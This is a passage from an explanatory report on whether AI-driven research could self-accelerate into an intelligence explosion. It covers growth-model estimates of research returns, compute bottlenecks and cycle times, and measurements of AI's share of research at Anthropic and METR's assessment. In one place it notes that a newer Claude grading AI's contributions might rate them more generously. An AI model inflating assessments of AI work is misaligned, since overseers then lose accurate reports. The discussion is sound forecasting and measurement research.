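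A λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with what λ is supposed to measure. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as a source of diminishing returns. Other versions of the model, including the one Ord discusses, require λ to be at most 1.

The effect on the forecast depends on how one corrects this. Setting λ to 1 and lowering β to keep *r* at 1.39 delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. Setting λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 reduces *r* to 0.99, and there is no acceleration. A λ above 1 may also mean that the estimates credit researchers with progress that came from something else, such as better hardware.

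### Estimates of *r*

The values in the example come from Ho and Whitfill's analysis for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, gives earlier estimates for several kinds of software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives another set. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several of these figures and derives an interval for chess from the published standard error.

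| Field | Source | Central estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | *Estimating Idea Production* | – | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Computer chess | *Estimating Idea Production* | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Learning by trial and error | *Estimating Idea Production* | – | 0.46 to 3.67 |
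| Logic-puzzle solvers | *Estimating Idea Production* | – | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | *Estimating Idea Production* | – | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Ho and Whitfill's interval for a third subfield of AI runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Seven of these nine intervals include 1, and the other two lie entirely above it. The central estimate is highest for language models, the field most relevant to the question, and lowest for chess, which has the best data.

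Some of these results are only weak evidence about *r*. Assuming the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, Ho and Whitfill's computer vision estimate is only about 1.7 times as probable when the true *r* is 1.3 as when it is 0.9. For their language model estimate, this likelihood ratio is about six, which would be fairly strong evidence if the method behind it were sound.

A single default value in a forecasting model can hide this spread. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, uses returns of 1.25 for software by default, a figure from the same study that found 0.825 for chess. It allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the underlying parameters, but the default run shows only a case where *r* is above 1.

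### Why past data can't settle it

The most serious problem is that computing power and research staff grew together. Some of the improvement in software may have been possible only because researchers had bigger computers to use it on. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains at high computing power than at low. Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. They estimated a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributed 2,700-fold to changes whose value depends on scale. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a gain of only about 2.6-fold that would have appeared at any scale.

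In a software-driven explosion, hardware stays fixed by definition. If most past software progress depended on growth in hardware, *r* with hardware fixed would be lower than the historical estimates, perhaps far lower.

Research labour is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill measure it by the number of people who have published in a field. If they define the field too narrowly, they miss researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas drove progress, and if they define it too broadly, they include people who contributed nothing. The ratio *r* depends on how fast the workforce grew, so a miscount distorts it if the number of missing or extra people grew at a different rate from the rest.

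Economists have checked models of this kind mainly against growth of a few percent a year. An automated workforce would take the model far outside that range. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. An AI system produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours, so the hardware could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if the systems were good enough. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

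For a company with 5,000 researchers, this would be a 4,000-fold increase. Even with λ at 0.5, the model implies that progress would immediately speed up 63-fold. The 17-month example leaves out this jump because it starts from today's pace. Either the example is far too cautious or, more plausibly, its model does not hold for workforces this large. In that case, a λ estimated from a few thousand people is weak evidence of how much 20 million AI systems would speed up progress.

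Most estimates of *r* ignore improvements made after a model's main training, as well as better tools and instructions for using it, which would make the estimates too low. They would also be too low if a more capable system is worth more than any number of weaker ones. But existing estimates measure how efficiently developers can train AI, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they can run it, and nobody knows whether returns are similar for both.

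Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For example, a laboratory could give some research teams twice as much AI labour as others while holding their hardware fixed, then compare the software they produce. Historical data can't provide that comparison because no one held the hardware fixed.

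### When some tasks still need people

The condition *r* > 1 applies to full automation. If AI can do 90% of research tasks and every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, the bottleneck that Thorstad described limits the speed-up to tenfold, because people must still do the other 10%. All the human researchers can move to those remaining tasks, which then get ten times as much human labour as before, but AI can't speed them up further. At 99% automation, the limit is a hundredfold.

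Fixed proportions are the strictest case. Researchers short of human judgement may be able to compensate by running many more analyses, for example. Tadepalli gives a general formula for the highest research output that people and unlimited AI labour could produce together:

*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

*L* is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The parameter σ measures how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the maximum speed-up is tenfold when σ is 0, a hundredfold when σ is 0.5 and about 370-fold when σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli adopts from *GATE*. No one has estimated σ for AI research itself, so the maximum could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

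The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, whatever the value of σ. An explosion could therefore happen without full automation, but only if the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking fast enough.

### More AI researchers and better ones

Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Under that model, enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

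Progress accelerates in his model only if both improve fast enough. If efficiency grows but capability doesn't, the human tasks eventually limit everything. If capability grows but efficiency doesn't, the fixed stock of hardware has to cover more and more tasks, with no additional AI labour to do them. He gives each a version of *r*:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labour,

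capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour).

An explosion requires both to be above 1. He measures research labour by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. He expresses all his rates as continuous growth, which makes this one 0.86 a year.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he infers the shrinking human share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to hardware. From these figures, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

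The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, and METR's tasks have clearer goals and are easier to score than most research. Fitting the same formula to all tasks longer than one hour gives a much lower rate of automation. Even with that lower rate, capability returns would be about 1.4 if nothing else changed, which is still above 1.

The efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. Dividing each measure by the growth of research labour shows how much the estimate depends on the measure used.

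| Measure of efficiency growth | Gain per year | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

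Three of the measures are slightly above the threshold and one is far below it. The disagreement is mostly about whether to count improvements that need ever-larger computers. Someone who counts them will find an explosion possible, unlike someone who expects them to stop when hardware stops growing.

Tadepalli's first measure is the most relevant because it concerns the cost of running AI rather than training it. But it comes from a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, while the staff numbers begin in 2022. Dividing growth rates is also risky, and *Estimating Idea Production* warns that it probably overstates the returns for computer chess substantially. If computing power for experiments counts as a research input alongside staff, inputs grow at about 1.15 a year and the efficiency returns fall to 0.80.

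To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each drawing values from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, within a model that may itself be wrong. He states that it is not the probability of an explosion.

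The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure next. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by efficiency progress, none of the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Measuring efficiency at the leading companies would be much more informative than further refining the time-horizon trend.

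The simulations with *r* above 1 also include some very slow explosions. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, with β at 1 and *r* at 1.07, the growth rate would take about seven years to rise tenfold instead of 17 months. Software quality would have to double 47 times in that period, a nearly 200 trillion-fold improvement, and progress would probably reach some limit first. An *r* slightly above 1 meets the mathematical definition of an explosion but gives little reason to expect years of progress within months.

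Tadepalli's model also leaves out some ways progress could be faster. It never reaches full automation, and an AI with better research judgement than any human counts only as more efficient at tasks people can already do. But the model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential obstacles.

### Computing power for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, separates computing power into three uses: running AI systems that do research, testing their ideas and training new systems. A shortage of computing power for any of these could weaken the feedback loop, as could a shortage of human labour or training data.

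The need for experiments could halt a software-driven explosion if more thinking can't replace them. Careful researchers may choose better experiments and need fewer, but they eventually have to test whether an idea works. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

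Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies change their ratio of computing power to staff when the relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is still λ > β. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing power limits what any number of AI researchers can achieve. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone would set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

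Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 yearly observations. If this estimate is right, labour and computing power are good substitutes, and limited hardware need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

They then used a different input, the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because experiments on small models may not show what works on large ones. The largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that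 additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

The data can't show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of the power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second equation, so its close fit to the data and its estimate near zero are both hard to interpret. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but adding the size of training runs changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

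Another argument counts against strong complementarity between research labour and raw computing power. Computing power per researcher has risen so much that, if the two had to stay in proportion, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago and the extra hardware would have been nearly useless. The argument is less persuasive when the input is near-frontier experiments, because each one needed more computing power as the models grew.

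Even if computing power limits progress, the limit may be high. If labour and experiments start with equal weight, and labour becomes unlimited while experiments stay fixed, research effort can at most double at an elasticity of 0.5 but can rise 32-fold at 0.83. With λ at 1, a 32-fold increase would initially fit a decade of progress into less than four months, then progress would slow as research became harder. Whitfill and Wu wouldn't call this an explosion, because their definition requires growth to keep accelerating without limit, but it would feel like one to people living through it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that no good estimate of the complementarity exists, although Epoch AI expects some because it is common elsewhere in the economy.

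More efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck on its own, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion. Researchers would also have to learn more from small experiments. If they could predict a frontier result from an experiment that used a thousandth of the compute, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute of one frontier run. They can already make some such predictions from very small models. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to make these predictions stays constant, so their negative result would not apply if AI researchers kept getting better at it. A study of how well small experiments predict large ones, and whether AI improves those predictions, would test this assumption.

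Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by letting systems generate attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research also gives quick feedback when a change makes training cheaper. Feedback in biology is usually slower because someone has to run a physical experiment. An AI could therefore become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at biology.

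### The time each cycle takes

If the worked example continues past 17 months, software quality reaches infinity after about 19 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. He traces the prediction to the equation's assumption that progress is continuous, so that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, AI systems have to finish a round of research, and often train a successor, before anyone can use the improvement.

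He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the *generation time*. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th cycle and Δ*A*ₙ is the improvement it brings, a singularity requires two things:

- The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many cycles fit into a limited time.
- The sum Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … grows without limit.

Both conditions are necessary. If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many fit before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so software quality stays finite however large the improvements become. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. If AI researchers run on chips whose speed doubles in two years, and the faster chips let them achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years.

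A self-improvement loop can reach infinity in finite time even if each improvement is smaller than the last. This happens, for example, if the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n*. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years instead, there is no singularity however much each cycle adds, because infinitely many cycles take for ever. So a singularity depends almost entirely on how quickly the cycle time falls towards zero.

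Real cycles seem unlikely to become that short. A new chip-making technology can take decades, and a better training method can take months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Large training runs currently take three months or more. In the worked example, the last three doublings before the 17-month mark take a total of two months, less than one such run. Developers could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far this can go.

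Progress can be very fast even if each cycle has a minimum length. If each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the last, growth is faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI shortened the cycles, settle into much faster exponential growth once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

In most versions of the model, *A* measures efficiency, so the result is an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Even unlimited labour might not produce a system that excels at work where nobody can reliably tell good answers from bad ones. An *r* above 1 is therefore evidence of faster progress in software, but Chalmers's correlation obstacle could still prevent that progress from producing superintelligence.

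Estimates of *r* also have a limit that better data can't remove, because they describe returns only over the range researchers have observed, while a singularity depends on returns at every later level. Ord concludes that local measurements can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He still counts measured returns above the threshold as evidence for one, and he suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their training cycles take. Chan and colleagues would also have companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would let outsiders estimate *r* for the leading companies' systems instead of inferring it from chess programs and image classifiers.

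## Checking for self-acceleration inside AI laboratories

Estimates of *r* mostly describe research that people did in the past. The leading AI companies now use AI for much of their research, so anyone with enough access could look for the feedback loop directly. Observers have five kinds of measurement to choose from, and each comes closer to the premise than the one before it:

1. *The share of code that AI writes* shows how heavily programmers rely on AI.
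2. *The share of research tasks that AI leads* shows how much work people have handed over.
3. *The time AI saves on a task* shows the gain for one person or one job.
4. *Research output* shows whether AI produces findings that hold up.
5. *The pace of capability gains with other inputs held fixed* shows whether the company as a whole improves its systems faster because of AI.

Only the last of these tests whether AI research can accelerate itself, and a single high reading would not be enough to show that it can. If AI assistance doubled the pace of progress but never raised it further, the company would advance twice as fast, with no intelligence explosion. The premise requires each better system to raise the pace again, by more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it.

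### Code and tasks

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company counts the merged lines it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from automatic code generators.

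If AI writes a high share of a laboratory's code, that is weak evidence that research has sped up. Compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, have produced nearly all machine code for decades without setting off an intelligence explosion. The speedup depends on how much of researchers' time writing code used to take. If it took 30% of a researcher's time and AI now did it instantly, the researcher would work at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast.

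Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because no one would have spent that long on them. People still have to review the code, and Anthropic says this has become a new bottleneck.

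The second measure comes from the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the work was at AL5, but more than 90% was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

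Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and an agent running on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. If a newer Claude rated AI's contributions more generously than an older one, the index would rise even if the work stayed the same. Outside experts could check for this by rating a random sample of the same tasks by hand.

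People may also move on to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old kinds. A list of old tasks would then exaggerate how much of the job AI does. Anthropic compared its sample with the tasks of January 2026 and found no increase in entirely new work done by people, which makes this distortion less likely.

The 26% figure would be hard to convert into a speedup even if it were accurate. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time, and supervising them takes no time, staff could do at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. AI may save more time on the much larger group of tasks it shares with people, but the index doesn't measure how much faster people finish those tasks with AI.

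A single percentage also doesn't show which tasks remain. Epoch AI has suggested a shared list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. Companies could use it to sort their usage logs into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". Two companies might both report 26%, but if one company's AI never chose an experiment, that task would be an obvious bottleneck there.

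### Time saved

Staff at AI companies believe AI makes them far more productive. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model said they produced about twelve times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

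METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February risk report, objecting to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

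One reason for METR's distrust is its own 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025. The gap between what they believed and what was measured is still a good reason to doubt polls. METR's follow-up suggested a speed-up, but the estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they wanted to use AI for. A trial that leaves out the tasks where AI helps most will underestimate the benefit, so this design becomes harder to use as AI improves.

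Tests with a fixed task avoid relying on what people report. Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The shared task makes comparing the models informative, but Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up in real training. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

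### Research output

AI systems do especially well at research when someone else has chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer. In one Anthropic project, agents running on Claude studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential they recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and an improvement would have to work at that size before it could speed up the next round.

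Open-ended questions are a harder test because a high score doesn't establish that the work is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that doing the engineering and producing a result experts accept are separate abilities. The first two measures on the list would not reveal this difference.

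OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets the company's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, recent gains on other tests had not carried over to OpenAI's own research problems. These claims are about what a model can do, so they don't establish how fast OpenAI as a whole is progressing.

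Research also depends on choosing what to do next. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Models are improving at this kind of judgement, but the 64% doesn't show that they have better judgement than the researchers, because it comes only from moments where the researchers had chosen poorly.

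### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest so far to the fifth measure. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

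METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. If the pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace. Anthropic would then be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). There is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against, so this estimate depends on METR's judgement about what else changed.

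The index may exaggerate the acceleration, because it covers tasks that are easy to verify and because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's own version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Epoch's public index shows no further acceleration through September 2026.

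Both findings can be right. Public scores leave out Anthropic's unreleased models, and a company catching up with its rivals can speed up while the industry's best score rises steadily. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. But he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

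Anthropic's earlier findings were lower. In September 2026, it found no sustained twofold acceleration, and thezvi reports that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 that month. The equivalent document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR explains that its figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. All three figures compare recent progress with an earlier period, so they are successive estimates of much the same thing. They can't show that the speed-up itself is growing, as it would under self-acceleration, and thezvi's "naive extrapolation" to full self-improvement in less than a year depends on that growth.

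METR's result still surprised people who expected little. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. The report is therefore fairly strong evidence against the view that AI adds little to the pace of a leading company. It is much weaker evidence about whether *r* will be above or below 1, because handing work to AI would raise the pace at first in either case.

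Taken together, the polls and the pace could even count against an explosion. In the growth model, increasing research labour by a factor of *m* multiplies the pace by *m*^λ. If AI had increased Anthropic's research labour twelvefold and the pace had only doubled, λ would be about 0.28, because 12^0.28 is about 2. A λ that low would put *r* far below 1, unless new ideas are becoming harder to find much more slowly than most estimates suggest. More likely, the twelvefold figure is far too high, and some of October's work will also take months to show up in new models. But for a given pace, a larger gain in productivity implies weaker returns, which weakens the case for citing both figures as signs of an explosion.

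*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, concludes that the feedback is strengthening but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues reach a similar judgement, and expect the gains from newer systems to be approaching that threshold. Both papers came out before METR's report, but nothing in METR's public findings overturns them, since a company can double its pace with AI while each further improvement adds less than the last. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

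Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His reasons are plausible, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and even METR and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret some of the redacted evidence. METR does not accept payment for its work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level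 of acceleration", so METR was evidently willing to contradict the company.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

A company could learn more by changing one input at a time. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that vary research teams' computing budgets and staff separately, which would show how much extra labour can make up for scarce hardware. AI workers are the easiest labour to add because a company can run more copies within hours.

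Suppose labour and computing power start with equal weight, and a company increases AI labour for only some teams. The growth in those teams' effective research effort depends heavily on the size of the increase, and also on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

| Elasticity | AI labour doubled | AI labour increased tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | No gain | No gain |
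| 0.5 | 1.33 times the effort | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate) | 1.47 times | 4.6 times |

Doubling the AI labour would barely distinguish the last three rows, because research output is too noisy to tell 1.33 from 1.47 with a few dozen teams. A tenfold increase would separate them clearly. If teams with ten times the AI labour found hardly more than the others, that would greatly lower confidence in a software-driven explosion, which relies entirely on adding AI labour to the same hardware. A large gain would raise confidence by less, because the experiment might use small models whose results don't hold at full size, and a few months of work would not show how quickly the good ideas run out.

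Another experiment would test whether better systems raise the pace further. A company could give some teams its newest model and others last year's, with the same hardware and number of people, and compare how much each group improves the company's training methods. If the newest model scored far higher on benchmarks but the teams using it made no more progress, capability gains would not be feeding back into research. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether the advantage was growing or shrinking. The teams could not share their discoveries with each other during the experiment, and a company racing its competitors might not accept that for long.

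### Indicators to follow over time

Companies can also check for self-acceleration by tracking ordinary records, without running an experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which concern human oversight more than speed. The paper stresses that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics are most useful together. For each of the metrics most relevant to self-acceleration, the table gives a result that should make someone less confident in an explosion.

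| Indicator | Result that would lower confidence | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | The yearly saving stays level or shrinks while AI takes over more research | Larger training runs can produce savings that look like better ideas |
| Performance of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | Mixed teams keep the same lead over AI-only teams through several generations of models | The people in the trials differ from year to year |
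| How researchers spend their time | The hours saved on coding reappear as hours spent checking AI's work | Tracking software can't record mental effort |
| Number of researchers | Companies keep needing more researchers for the same rate of progress | People can become more valuable until AI can do the last remaining tasks |
| Share of computing power that runs AI for internal research | The share stays flat as models improve | A company may need the hardware for its customers |
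| Computing power as a share of research spending | The share stops rising | Changes in wages or chip prices also move it |

The first row is the most valuable because it measures the efficiency progress that dominated the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. But it does not show whether the best possible score is improving. The resources needed to score 50% on a test could keep falling while the best possible score stayed at 75%. Many efficiency gains also depend on scale, so a company would have to report its savings at a fixed scale for the figure to be relevant to an explosion with fixed hardware.

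The number of researchers is the easiest measure to misread, because a company may keep hiring even as automation succeeds. When AI does nine-tenths of the work, each person doing the rest can get far more done, so the company may want more of them. Continued hiring is evidence against an intelligence explosion only if progress per researcher doesn't rise.

Companies hold nearly all of these data and have more reason to share some than others. Strong benchmark results help with marketing and recruitment, but a company may leave out weak ones. Anthropic has published the share of its AI research computing power that went to safety work, about 6% in one week of July 2026, but estimating *r* requires a different breakdown. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI use inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

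*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies confidentially report the most sensitive figures, including their use of computing power, to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Outsiders could estimate the number of researchers and how computing power is divided from public sources such as LinkedIn profiles and financial reports. But public sources cannot replace the experiments, which only a company with its own frontier models and spare hardware can run.

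## Testing whether capable AI transforms the economy

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected the resulting rise in productivity to be "not greatly accelerated". In today's terms, Simon forecast AGI and rejected transformative AI. These beliefs are consistent because machines can have an ability without changing output, jobs or wages much, and a benchmark score is evidence only about the ability. Even Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because scientific experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time.

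In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus disagreed with Simon, arguing that productivity would greatly accelerate if computers could do everything people do. His paper is a good model for testing such a claim. He worked out how computers could speed up a whole economy, derived what official statistics would show if this were happening, and checked the statistics.

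### How cheap computing could speed up growth

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth did not speed up to match. Nordhaus argues that this is because "the economy does not run on bits alone". People need food as well as information, and companies also need labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheap information on growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace other goods in what people buy, or other inputs in what companies produce.

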